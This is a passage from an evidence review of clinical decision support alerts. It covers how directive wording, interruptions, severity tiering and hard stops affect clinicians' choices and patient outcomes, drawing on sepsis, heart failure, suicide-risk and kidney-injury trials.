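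Weakening all advice by the same proportion moves a clinician's results back towards what she would achieve alone. That improves them only if the advice, as she uses it, does more harm than good, and then the hospital would do better to switch the software off. Bias complicates this calculation because biased advice harms particular groups of patients. A hospital might reasonably accept a few more errors overall to avoid sending the police to Black and Muslim patients who need medical help.

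### Adding a recommendation to information

Another way to make advice less directive is to show the clinician organised information and leave out the recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six American health systems. The participants listened to recordings about 12 injured children, based on real cases, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether each needed brain surgery. The researchers chose cases in which at least one of these decisions was close. Each recording lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had 30 seconds afterwards to finish answering.

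In three cases, participants had no support. In another three, a display listed each finding as it came up in the recording and marked abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment when the recording ended. The researchers simulated the system to control its errors, and made three of each participant's 12 recommendations wrong.

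Participants were more likely to be right with information and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone had a smaller and uncertain benefit (1.26, 0.79 to 1.98). The comparison between the two displays, which is the most relevant to directive wording, favoured the one with recommendations, but not significantly (1.44, 0.96 to 2.14).

Another reason for caution is that chance may be responsible for part of the apparent benefit of recommendations. Participants chose some of their final answers while the recording was still playing, before the recommendations appeared and while the two displays looked the same. Of these answers, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information alone. Some participants later changed a wrong answer, which removed it from this group, but too few did so to explain the whole gap.

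The recommendations that participants did see changed few answers. When a correct recommendation appeared after participants had chosen the wrong answer, they switched to the correct one in 15 of 66 decisions (a RAIR of 23%). When a wrong recommendation appeared after they had chosen the right answer, they kept their answer in 29 of 31 decisions (an RSR of 94%). In a third of all decisions in these cases, participants moved on before the recommendation appeared.

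These figures show little sign that explicit recommendations led experienced clinicians to make mistakes. However, most of the clinicians had made up their minds before they saw the recommendation, which might have had more influence at the start of the case. Eighteen clinicians said they took the recommendations into account, and 12 said they ignored them. In earlier interviews, one physician had complained that a label such as "medium risk" left her unsure whether the system was recommending treatment.

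### One recommendation or several options

The largest recent experiment found the opposite of what the crisis-line results might suggest. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids, diuretics and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had already scored every combination without seeing the computer's advice, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest score for that patient.

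The advice came from a predictive model that compared each patient with 100 similar ones. One group of physicians saw the single treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death. Another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without advice. The researchers expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving more of the reasoning to them.

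Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions when they saw a single recommendation, 47.9% when they saw options to consider, 42.9% when they saw options to avoid, and 47.1% when they saw no advice. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 1.39 to 3.12), so no format was significantly better than no advice.

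The result also depends somewhat on how the researchers measure quality. They had originally planned to compare the experts' full seven-point scores rather than the share of optimal choices. On those scores, a single recommendation had a smaller advantage over options to avoid, and the difference was only just significant (odds ratio 1.46, *p* = 0.049).

In these cases, a physician who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose that plan more often than physicians without advice (26.8% compared with 8.0%), and Sivaraman and colleagues found no clear sign that they were more reluctant to follow it when it was bad. But when it was bad, they often chose a plan one step away, for example by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the advice on blood pressure drugs. These neighbouring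 plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

Physicians who saw several options were less selective. They chose a suggested plan in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% without advice, and did so about as often when the suggestions were poor as when they were good. Some said opposing suggestions were frustrating. Physicians shown options to avoid chose those plans less often, even when the plans were good, and 23 participants said they would rather see what to do.

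Sivaraman and colleagues think a single recommendation let physicians focus more on the patient. A few physicians said a surprising recommendation made them reconsider the case. This explanation is tentative, because the researchers added the analysis of neighbouring plans after collecting the data, and only seven people mentioned thinking harder.

The experiment is good evidence against assuming that less prescriptive advice is safer. It is weaker evidence about directive wording, since even the single recommendation politely introduced its plan as one "you may want to consider". The formats also contained different information, and an accurate list of treatments to avoid may not help clinicians much in choosing among the rest.

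The choices available may also partly explain why the sepsis and crisis-line results differ. Crisis-line participants could only call the police or send medical help, so resisting the advice meant rejecting it completely. Sepsis physicians could accept part of a recommendation and improve the rest. Directive advice may be less dangerous when clinicians can adjust it.

### Rewording alerts in a working hospital

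All of these experiments used written or recorded cases. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes how NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, tested changes to two alerts in its live records system.

One alert interrupted nurses as they filled in a screening form and reminded them to order a flu vaccine for hospital patients. They accepted it only 2% of the time. Interviews suggested this was because many nurses believed they needed a doctor's signature to order the vaccine, although hospital rules let them order it themselves. A new version had a simpler heading and the words "RN to order" (RN stands for registered nurse), followed by a note that no cosignature was necessary. This version was more directive and also corrected the nurses' mistake.

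The hospital randomly assigned about 4,000 patients to the old or new alert for five weeks. The alert kept reappearing until someone ordered the vaccine or the patient stopped qualifying, so a more effective version should have appeared less often. The old one appeared 23.6 times per patient per day and the new one 23.1 times (*p* = 0.52). Because the hospital randomised patients rather than nurses, nurses probably saw both versions, sometimes on the same day. Anything they learned from the new text would also have affected how they responded to the old one, which may have hidden a real effect.

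The team then found that nurses were dismissing the alert without realising that it would come back the next time they saved the form. The team removed the dismiss button, so nurses had to order the vaccine or select a reason for not ordering it. Pressing "accept" now placed the order automatically. After these changes, the alert appeared 8.4 times per patient per day, 64% less often than before.

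The team compared different months instead of running a randomised trial because they thought it would be wrong to withhold the improvement. Still, it is hard to attribute such a large drop to the season. The effect on patients is less clear. At discharge, 90.8% of patients met the hospital's vaccination standard during the randomised test, compared with 87.7% after the button was removed. The change spared nurses many interruptions, but there is no sign that it led to more vaccinations.

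The other alert encouraged doctors in outpatient clinics to help smokers quit, and appeared on the screen without interrupting them. The hospital randomly assigned each clinic one of three messages. In the first round, doctors accepted the alert 27% of the time with the message that counselling would bring in revenue, 21% with the message that it was part of good care, and 25% with the message that the institution expected it. Later rounds added pictures. Austrian and colleagues found no significant difference in any round and suggest that changes to an alert's presentation may be too small to alter habits.

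The trial was not precise enough to rule out useful effects, such as a new sentence changing acceptance by ten percentage points, which would matter to a hospital. Compared with the message about institutional expectations, the financial message had an odds ratio of 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.67. If doctors accept the institutional message 25% of the time, that interval corresponds to acceptance rates of roughly 14% to 36% for the financial message.

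The interval is wide even though the first round included almost 27,000 alerts, because the hospital randomised whole clinics and doctors within a clinic tend to behave alike. Thousands of alerts from one clinic therefore add much less information than the same number spread across many clinics. The health system also reorganised some clinics during the trial, and acceptance rates had differed between the groups before the trial began.

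There is weak evidence that the institutional message increased acceptance. Acceptance rose from 21% to 25% in those clinics when the message appeared, and hardly changed in the other two groups. But no group kept the original alert, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance among a limited number of clinics.

The wording change in the flu test mostly clarified who could act, and the tobacco test varied the reason for acting, so neither compared directive with descriptive wording. Both tests are evidence that small changes of text can fail in practice, but they do not contradict the crisis-line experiment.

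### The case for firm verbs

Guidance for people who write alerts nonetheless tends to favour directive language. In *Assessment of 3 standards-based clinical decision support (CDS) tools*, Isabelle, Ip and colleagues (2025) describe alerts about scans for pulmonary embolism (PE, a blood clot in the lung) and breast cancer. They chose definite verbs, as in "Please assess PE risk", over passive statements that an assessment "can be performed" or that doctors may assess risk in some patients. They also put the steps in the order the doctor should follow.

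They say research has shown that definite statements make alerts more effective. They cite a 1999 psychology article by Heaps and Henley on how wording affects the perception of hazards and warnings, not a study of clinicians using alerts. In their own evaluation, they checked whether the alerts appeared for the right patients in a test system and asked four doctors for their opinions, but they did not measure whether the verbs changed anyone's decisions.

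The advice to use firm verbs may still be sound. A busy doctor can understand "assess the risk before ordering the scan" faster than a sentence that hints at it, and there is little reason to be vague when the guideline is clear. But a firm verb might also discourage doctors from checking the alert, which would do harm whenever the alert is wrong. This evidence doesn't rule that out.

Clinicians do not always prefer firm wording. In *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing*, Lee, Abdel-Rahman and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians use draft alerts about antibiotics for children. One alert appeared when a clinician prescribed an antibiotic for a viral infection, which antibiotics cannot treat. A participant suggested wording it as if she had forgotten to record a second diagnosis, rather than made a bad decision. The team rewrote it that way, and the next three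 clinicians liked it.

This wording may be more tactful, but it could also make a bad prescription easier to justify, because it invites the clinician to add a diagnosis. A doctor who wants to prescribe the antibiotic anyway might add one too readily. Lee and colleagues measured clinicians' satisfaction and whether they could complete the tasks, but not the quality of their prescribing. Average satisfaction with this alert was slightly lower in the last group of clinicians than in the first (3.7 compared with 4.1 out of 5), but each group had only three people, so the difference means little.

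Researchers have recognised for some time that wording needs proper testing. In *Endorsement, Prior Action, and Language*, Chattopadhyay, Duke and Bolchini (2016) proposed design choices for drug alerts. These included whether the language is descriptive, prescriptive or "reflective", what tone it takes, and whether the message seems to come from a computer, a colleague or someone in authority. They planned to test their designs with physicians but had not yet done so.

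### A redesigned alert that changed prescribing

The strongest evidence that an alert's design can change treatment comes from a Colorado trial reported in *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues, 2021). The patients had a form of heart failure for which guidelines recommend one of three beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. The health system randomly assigned 28 primary care clinics to an alert from its software supplier or to one that the researchers had designed with clinicians and patients. Both alerts interrupted doctors when they opened the chart of a patient who was not on a recommended drug.

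The new alert led to a prescription in 15 of 106 cases (14%), while the commercial alert led to none in 59. The researchers stopped the trial early because the commercial alert was having no effect. The difference in reported adoption rates (62% for the new alert, 29% for the commercial one) is less informative than it looks, because an alert counted as adopted if the clinician did anything other than dismiss it outright, and only the commercial alert had a dismiss button.

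The new alert made the recommended action more explicit. It offered the three drugs at their starting doses and let the doctor prepare an order on the same screen, whereas the commercial alert opened a separate page with many drugs, doses and tests. One doctor said of the new version, "It's much clearer in terms of what you're asking me".

However, the new version also showed recent blood pressure and heart rate, explained the benefit of treatment, used colour for abnormal values and said that asthma was not a reason to withhold the drug. Any of these could have caused the change in prescribing, so the trial cannot show how much came from directive wording. There were also few prescriptions, and the analysis treated each alert as independent even though the researchers had randomised whole clinics.

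The trial gives a small example of how making advice easy to follow can cause errors. The quickest way to close the new alert was to press "accept", which prepared an order for one of the drugs. Two clinicians accidentally ordered a beta-blocker this way. The pharmacy processed both prescriptions, but neither patient collected theirs. Trinkley and colleagues excluded these two orders from the 15. They knew a different default would probably prevent such mistakes but worried it would also make the alert less effective.

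The new alert was also sometimes wrong. A chart review found that 10 of the 61 patients who triggered it had an intolerance of beta-blockers or another reason to avoid them. The researchers saw no harmful drug reactions among patients who received a prescription, and neither of the two patients with a recorded allergy received one. But 15 prescriptions are too few to show how often doctors would follow the alert when it was wrong.

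### Why written cases and live alerts may differ

Wording can only influence someone who reads it. Participants in an experiment have agreed to read the case and usually have little else to do, but a clinician on a ward may close an alert by habit. When Trinkley and colleagues interviewed clinicians who had seen the commercial alert, none remembered it, even after looking at a picture of it. A different verb would probably not have affected them. Removing a dismiss button affects even clinicians who don't read the text.

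Rewording an alert may also have less effect when clinicians see it repeatedly. Ancker and colleagues found that primary care clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. Participants in the crisis-line experiment saw eight messages, all new, whereas a nurse at NYU might see the same flu alert many times in a shift.

Acting on advice also takes more effort in a real hospital than in a written case, where following the advice and rejecting it each take one click. In a hospital, a doctor may have to find an order form, talk to the patient or wait for a test. An alert that already contains the order removes some of this work, which may help explain why the Colorado alert succeeded and the text changes at NYU did not.

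A doctor on a ward also knows things about the patient that the software does not, which could make her less dependent on its advice. But she is busier than a participant in an experiment and has less time to question it. Written cases could therefore either exaggerate or understate the danger of directive wording. Written cases probably give a better idea of how clinicians respond to advice they have read, while live trials show the effect of advice that many clinicians don't read.

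Experimenters can also plant wrong advice and see who follows it, whereas the NYU tests counted how often an alert appeared or how often doctors accepted it, which doesn't show whether their decisions were good. No live trial described here varied only an alert's directness and then checked how clinicians responded when the alert was wrong.

### Language models

The evidence is thinnest for language models. The crisis-line experiment used one, but only to choose which fixed message the participant saw. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how directly a language model phrases its advice to clinicians while keeping the content the same.

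*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to this question. It reports a randomised experiment with radiologists that compared formats for a model's explanations of its diagnoses, which is a separate matter from whether the advice is worded as an instruction.

The results for alerts may not apply to language models. An alert usually contains one instruction, whereas a language model's answer can mix firm instructions, suggestions and background in a few paragraphs. Its wording can also change from one answer to the next, so a hospital cannot approve the exact wording in advance, but it can tell the model how to write. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (2026) found that GPT-5's wording matched the strength of guideline recommendations better when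 the prompt asked it to. The study examined only the model's answers, not what doctors did with them.

Readers may also not notice the change in wording. In *But it sounded confident* (2026), members of the public rated a chatbot's medical advice as confident whether the researchers had written it in a confident or a tentative tone. Clinicians may be more likely to notice the difference, but researchers testing directive wording would need to check whether they do before interpreting a finding of no effect.

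## Does interrupting clinicians change their decisions and help patients?

Interrupting a clinician makes her more likely to see an alert, but takes her attention away from something else. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on whether success is measured by compliance, process of care or health outcomes. Compliance is the clinician's response to the alert itself, such as pressing "accept". Process of care is what the patient then receives, such as a test or a drug. Health outcomes are what happens to the patient afterwards. Better compliance does not always change care, and a change in care does not always make patients healthier.

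Administrators and clinicians in the same hospital may also want different things from an alert. The interviews in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* suggest that administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to a safety incident, while clinicians wanted it to change treatment and improve patients' outcomes.

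### The same alert with and without an interruption

Walsh and colleagues compared two ways of showing the same warning at three neurology clinics of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. *JAMA Network Open* published the trial in January 2025, and HealthDay (2025) summarised its main results. When a patient checked in, software used the patient's records to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the system randomly used one of the two displays to suggest that the clinician assess the patient's suicide risk.

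The noninterruptive version showed the words "Elevated Suicide Risk Score" in a panel summarising the patient's record, and clinicians could hover over them to open the full alert. The interruptive version had the same panel but also opened the full alert in a pop-up window. Over six months, the trial covered 596 visits, about 8% of all visits to the clinics. Clinicians decided to screen the patient in 121 of 289 visits with the interruptive alert (42%) and 12 of 307 with the noninterruptive one (4%), an odds ratio of 17.70 (95% confidence interval 6.42 to 48.79). Because the alerts had the same content, the pop-up window is the only likely cause of so large a difference.

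However, deciding to screen only required a click in the alert. The researchers also checked the notes from every visit for a documented assessment. They found one after 63 of the 121 decisions to screen in the interruptive group (52%) and 11 of the 12 in the noninterruptive group (92%). Clinicians who opened the alert themselves presumably meant to act on it, while some of those who got a pop-up may have chosen an answer just to close it. Others may have assessed the patient without writing it down. Even so, the interruption led to more documented assessments (22% of visits compared with 4%).

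In the same clinics a year earlier, before the alerts, clinicians documented an assessment in 7.7% of visits by similar patients. The 4% appears to leave out assessments by clinicians who never clicked on the noninterruptive alert, so the difference doesn't mean that the alert discouraged screening.

The trial cannot show whether the extra screening helped anyone. No patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt or suicidal thoughts in the next 30 days, and the researchers had planned the trial's size around screening decisions, which are far more common. The lack of attempts also raises doubts about the warnings, because if every patient had a risk of at least 2%, about 12 attempts should have followed the 596 visits. Either the records missed some attempts or the software overestimated the risk in these clinics. If it overestimated the risk, many of the extra assessments went to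 patients who did not need them.

Interruption had a smaller effect on treatment in a trial of alerts about heart failure. *Interrupting providers with clinical decision support to improve care for heart failure* (Blecker, Austrian and colleagues, 2019) studied 958 hospital stays by patients whose hearts pumped weakly. The alert recommended an ACE inhibitor, a drug that widens blood vessels and eases the heart's work. Whether the alert interrupted clinicians depended on whether the patient's record number was even or odd. At discharge, 79.6% of patients in the interruptive group were taking an ACE inhibitor or a closely related drug, compared with 74.2% in the noninterruptive group (*p* = 0.05).

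Yet clinicians responded to only 1.7% of the interruptive alerts. The two results are compatible because this one is measured per alert and the other per patient. The system triggered a median of 14 alerts per stay, and at least 32 in a quarter of stays. A single response can be enough to get a patient treated, even after clinicians have dismissed the same alert 20 times. Clinicians responded at least once in 40.6% of stays with the interruptive alert, compared with 13.1% with the noninterruptive one. If the 40.6% had exactly one response each, 100 stays would produce about 41 responses. At a response rate of 1.7%, that implies about 2,400 alerts, or 24 per stay, which is plausible because some stays had far more alerts than the median.

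Many of the responses were reasons for not prescribing an ACE inhibitor. Clinicians reported that the patient had a reason to avoid the drug in 33.1% of stays with the interruptive alert, compared with 11.3% with the noninterruptive one. They ordered it within 12 hours of an alert in 17.6% of stays with the interruptive alert and 10.3% with the noninterruptive one. A hospital that looked only at the 1.7% might have switched off an alert that was probably improving care.

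The interruptions might still have been justified. With an increase of 5.4 percentage points, one extra patient goes home on the drug for about every 19 stays. At 24 alerts per stay, that is about 440 interruptions for each extra patient treated. Blecker and colleagues leave open whether the benefit was worth this burden. Much of the burden came from repetition, so showing the alert twice a day might have kept most of the benefit with far fewer interruptions, but they did not test this.

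*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, a study of software that prompts clinicians to help patients stop smoking, also found that clinicians responded far more to interruptive alerts than to noninterruptive ones. Postponing the interruptive alert saved no time over completing it, partly because a postponed alert came back.

### Interruptions that achieved little

Choosing Wisely is a campaign by the American Board of Internal Medicine to reduce unnecessary tests and treatments. *Interruptive Electronic Alerts for Choosing Wisely Recommendations* (2022) describes five simultaneous trials, each comparing five outpatient clinics that had an interruptive alert with five that did not. The alerts discouraged unnecessary care such as vitamin D tests, ultrasound scans of the neck arteries, and the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. None of the alerts detectably reduced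 unwanted orders, but with so few clinics in each group, the trials could have missed a modest effect.

Doctors who had seen the PSA alert later triggered it much less often than doctors in the control clinics (rate ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52), so the interruption may have taught them. A doctor who learns from an alert stops placing the order that triggers it, so the alert's acceptance rate does not count her later good decisions. But the PSA finding was one result among five alerts, the researchers planned the analysis after the trial, and the clinics' overall PSA orders did not clearly fall.

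These alerts may have failed because they were meant to stop doctors from doing something they had already decided to do, whereas the suicide and heart failure alerts reminded clinicians to do something they might have forgotten. This explanation has some support from *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 122 controlled trials that compared decision support with usual care. The effect was 4.0 percentage points (0.1 to 7.9) larger for software that encouraged neglected care than for software that discouraged unnecessary care. The two kinds of software came from different trials, so the difference could have other causes.

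A hospital may be able to safely remove an interruption that achieves nothing. Doctors often put a patient's medicines on hold, for example before an operation, and someone has to remember to restart them. *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) describes an alert at the University of Iowa that interrupted clinicians when at least two medicines had been on hold for more than 48 hours. Clinicians clicked on the alert 33,632 times (about three times per hospital stay) in the six months before the hospital made it noninterruptive, and 305 times in the six months after.

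Patients' medicines stayed on hold for about as long as before. Among those on hold for more than 48 hours, the median was 81.5 hours with the interruptive alert and 85.6 hours without it (*p* = 0.22). Clinicians evidently clicked on the alert without restarting medicines much sooner.

The evidence that the change was safe is weaker. Staff did not report more safety incidents involving held medicines, but hospital staff report only some incidents. A median also may not reflect a few patients whose essential medicine stayed on hold far too long. Because the study compared two periods, another change at the hospital could have masked a small effect. Still, only a fairly large undetected benefit would justify more than 30,000 clicks.

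### Sorting alerts by severity

Hospitals can reserve interruptions for more serious alerts by tiering, which means sorting alerts by severity and showing each level differently. For example, a hospital might use a hard stop for drug combinations that doctors should almost never prescribe, an interruptive alert for other serious risks, and a noninterruptive alert for minor ones. AI Consult, a language-model tool for clinics, uses traffic-light colours in a similar way. Tiering is meant to make interruptions rarer so that clinicians take them more seriously.

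There is little evidence from trials about whether varying an alert's appearance by urgency (tiering) works. Only three of the 122 trials in the meta-analysis by Kwan and colleagues used tiered alerts. The estimated difference between those three and the rest was −0.5 percentage points (confidence interval −11.4 to 10.4), so tiering could be very helpful, harmful or neither.

Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore. The hospital had been interrupting clinicians for drug interactions that its database labelled either severe or intermediate, and both kinds of alert looked the same. In January 2014 it stopped showing the intermediate ones. In the following five months, 16.0% of drug orders triggered an alert of any kind, down from 25.6% in the five months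 before. Clinicians erased 7.4% of the orders that triggered alerts, up from 5.3%.

The researchers looked separately at orders that triggered only one alert, because it was then clear which alert the clinician was responding to. Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, from 2.1% to 3.9%. This rise does not show that clinicians read the alerts more carefully once there were fewer of them. If they had always accepted severe alerts more often than intermediate ones, acceptance could have risen just as much without any change in their behaviour. The table uses the real totals with a hypothetical split between severe and intermediate alerts before the change.

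| Interaction alerts | Shown before | Accepted before | Shown after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |
| Intermediate | 14,756 | 223 (1.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19,217 | 398 (2.1%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |

Clinicians' responses to the kinds of alert that the hospital had not changed are a better test of attention. They accepted 7.7% of alerts about duplicate drugs both before and after the change, and their acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. If alert fatigue had been making them ignore these alerts, they should have accepted more of them after the change. Five months may have been too short for habits to change, and clinicians still saw many alerts, but this is evidence against the idea that removing some alerts will quickly make clinicians heed the rest.

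The change spared clinicians interruptions on more than 22,000 orders in five months, which is a benefit even if they read the remaining alerts no more carefully. But they also accepted 223 fewer interaction alerts. Some of those lost acceptances might have protected a patient, while in other cases the clinician might have erased the order and then entered it again. The researchers could not tell how often clinicians re-entered orders, and they did not measure harm.

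Tiering also depends on the severity label reflecting the danger to a particular patient. A database grades a pair of drugs, but the risk also depends on the patient's other illnesses and treatment. Knight and colleagues cite a study of drugs that can cause a dangerous heart rhythm by lengthening the QT interval. In that study, restricting alerts to the drugs with the clearest effect would not have made the remaining alerts more accurate, and would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk. A hospital that removes a tier based on labels alone may therefore lose useful warnings as well as useless ones.

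### Hard stops

A hard stop goes further than an interruptive alert because the clinician cannot simply dismiss it. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a study by Procop and colleagues of a hard stop for duplicate laboratory tests. Doctors who wanted to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests had to phone the laboratory. They phoned about only 3% of the blocked orders, and the policy avoided $183,586 in costs over two years. That figure accounts for the laboratory staff's time but not the time doctors spent on the phone. The low override rate is also hard to interpret, since a doctor with a good reason to repeat a test might skip it to avoid the phone call.

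Blocking a drug can do more harm than blocking a repeat test. Strom and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia between August 2006 and February 2007. The alert blocked orders for warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that increases the risk of bleeding. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians either to the alert or to standard practice, in which a pharmacist warned them about the combination.

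According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, and 342 of these triggered an alert. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%), an effect on prescribing that few other alerts have matched.

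The trial nevertheless ended early. Four patients in the hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reported that the university's review board stopped the trial and that none of the four patients came to harm. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom saying that the alert "actually hurt people". He may have counted the delay itself as harm, because an untreated infection or clot can become dangerous within days.

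The hard stop delayed treatment for four patients. Clinicians in the hard-stop group responded in the desired way to 111 alerts, compared with about 26 if they had behaved like the control group. The hard stop therefore prevented about 85 quick reorders of dangerous combinations, or about 21 for each patient whose treatment it delayed. If a delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the alert would do more good than harm only if more than about one in 21 of those reorders would have caused a serious bleed. The trial did not measure how many bleeds the alert prevented, so it cannot show whether the benefit outweighed the harm. A review board has good reason to be cautious when the delays are definite and the benefit is only presumed.

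The desired response also measured compliance, so a clinician who gave up an order that her patient urgently needed would have counted as a success. A hard stop makes clinicians follow more of the correct warnings (a higher RAIR) but also makes it harder for them to reject the incorrect ones (a lower RSR). Hard stops are easier to justify when almost no patient needs the blocked order, or when waiting does little harm.

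### Kidney alerts and deaths

A sudden decline in kidney function, called acute kidney injury, affects roughly 15% of hospital patients. Doctors often miss it because it causes no symptoms, so many hospitals have introduced alerts. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested one in 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The system randomly assigned each patient to usual care or to an alert that popped up whenever a clinician opened their chart. A clinician could silence the alert for 48 hours by agreeing or disagreeing that the patient had acute kidney injury. The alert linked to a list of low-risk tests but did not recommend treatment for the individual patient.

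The alert changed care slightly. Clinicians recorded the diagnosis for 70.0% of patients in the alert group and 63.0% in the usual-care group. Within 24 hours, they had ordered a fluid drip for 38.4% of the alert group and 34.8% of the usual-care group, and a urine test for 17.0% and 14.9%. They were no more likely to consult a kidney specialist. Patients did not benefit overall. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had a worsening injury, needed dialysis or died (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

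The results for deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals were very different from those at the teaching hospitals. The table shows deaths within 14 days. The numbers for the teaching hospitals are the totals minus the numbers for the non-teaching hospitals.

| | Deaths with alert | Deaths with usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
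| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| All six hospitals | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) | 1.00 (0.85 to 1.17) |

If the alert really caused the extra deaths at the non-teaching hospitals, it killed about one in 14 of the patients assigned to it there. The result should be taken seriously, partly because the researchers had decided to look for differences between hospitals before the alert began at either of these two. The relative risk also differed significantly between teaching and non-teaching hospitals (*p* = 0.001). Adjusting for how ill the patients were at the start reduced the relative risk at the non-teaching hospitals, but only to 1.58. Two years before the trial, 8.6% of patients with kidney injury at these hospitals had died within 14 days, the same as in the usual-care group. The usual-care group's death rate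 was therefore not unusually low, though the alert group's may have been unusually high by chance.

However, the researchers decided to group the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing that results varied. Six hospitals can form two groups in 31 ways, and some of those groupings will show a difference by chance. The planned test, which compared all six hospitals without grouping them, gave a *p*-value of 0.05 for deaths. Multiplying the more impressive *p*-value, 0.001, by 31 as a crude correction gives about 0.03. That correction is probably too harsh, since teaching status is a more natural way to divide hospitals than most of the 31, but it doesn't account for the other outcomes the researchers examined. On balance, the statistical evidence for a difference is moderate.

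The overall results are another reason for caution. Deaths were equally common in the two groups across the whole trial, so the 27 or so extra deaths at the non-teaching hospitals were offset by about as many fewer deaths at the teaching hospitals. The alert may have killed patients in one kind of hospital and saved them in the other, but even if it had no effect anywhere, chance would produce more deaths at some hospitals and fewer at others, and these differences would cancel out in the total.

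The alert's effects on treatment also seem too small to explain so many deaths. The death rate at the non-teaching hospitals was seven percentage points higher with the alert, but across the whole trial the alert increased orders for fluid drips by only about four points and changed other treatment even less. Wilson and colleagues looked for a cause in fluids, drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert, and the number of other alerts, and found none. They suggest that alerts might distract clinicians from more important care or make them feel they have to do something. Larger hospitals might also have better safeguards against mistakes such as wrong doses. The trial did not test these ideas.

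An earlier trial by Wilson's team gives little support to the finding. Slightly more patients died with the alert (7.7% compared with 7.1%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that the apparent harm in the earlier trial was more dialysis on surgical wards. In the 2021 trial, the alert's effect was much the same for medical and other patients. The apparent harm was in a different subgroup each time, as one would expect if it were due to chance.

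Wilson and colleagues describe the result as a hypothesis for further research and say it is too early to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status. Yet they also write that the assumption of minimal risk, which they had relied on to run the trial without asking patients for consent, "proved incorrect". That claim goes further than their evidence. The possibility of harm is still a good reason to test such alerts before using them widely, especially since this one had no overall benefit.

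Later evidence on kidney alerts is mixed. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies, including both of these trials, with 41,837 patients in total. Alerts made no clear difference to deaths (relative risk 0.96, 0.89 to 1.03). Patients in the alert groups were less likely to receive anti-inflammatory painkillers that can damage the kidneys (0.75, 0.59 to 0.95) and more likely to have dialysis (1.16, 1.05 to 1.28). More dialysis could mean doctors recognised serious cases sooner, or that they treated some patients who would have recovered without it.

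Kidney injury was also less likely to get worse in patients whose doctors received alerts (0.91, 0.84 to 0.99). The benefit seemed larger when the alert came with recommendations for care (0.85, 0.77 to 0.93). This is weak evidence that recommendations make interruptions work better, because it comes from comparing four studies, two of which were not randomised, with the 2021 trial, the only other study that measured this outcome.

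### From better care to better health

Across many kinds of decision support, Kwan and colleagues found a modest improvement in the process of care. In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received the care that the software recommended. Decision support increased this proportion by an average of 5.8 percentage points (4.0 to 7.6). The effect varied widely, and a quarter of trials reported improvements of 10 to 62 points. Interruptive systems improved care by 3.2 points more than noninterruptive ones, but the confidence interval (−0.4 to 6.7) included zero. This comparison was between trials, so it is weaker evidence about interruption than the Vanderbilt and heart failure trials, which randomised or alternated patients between two versions of the same alert.

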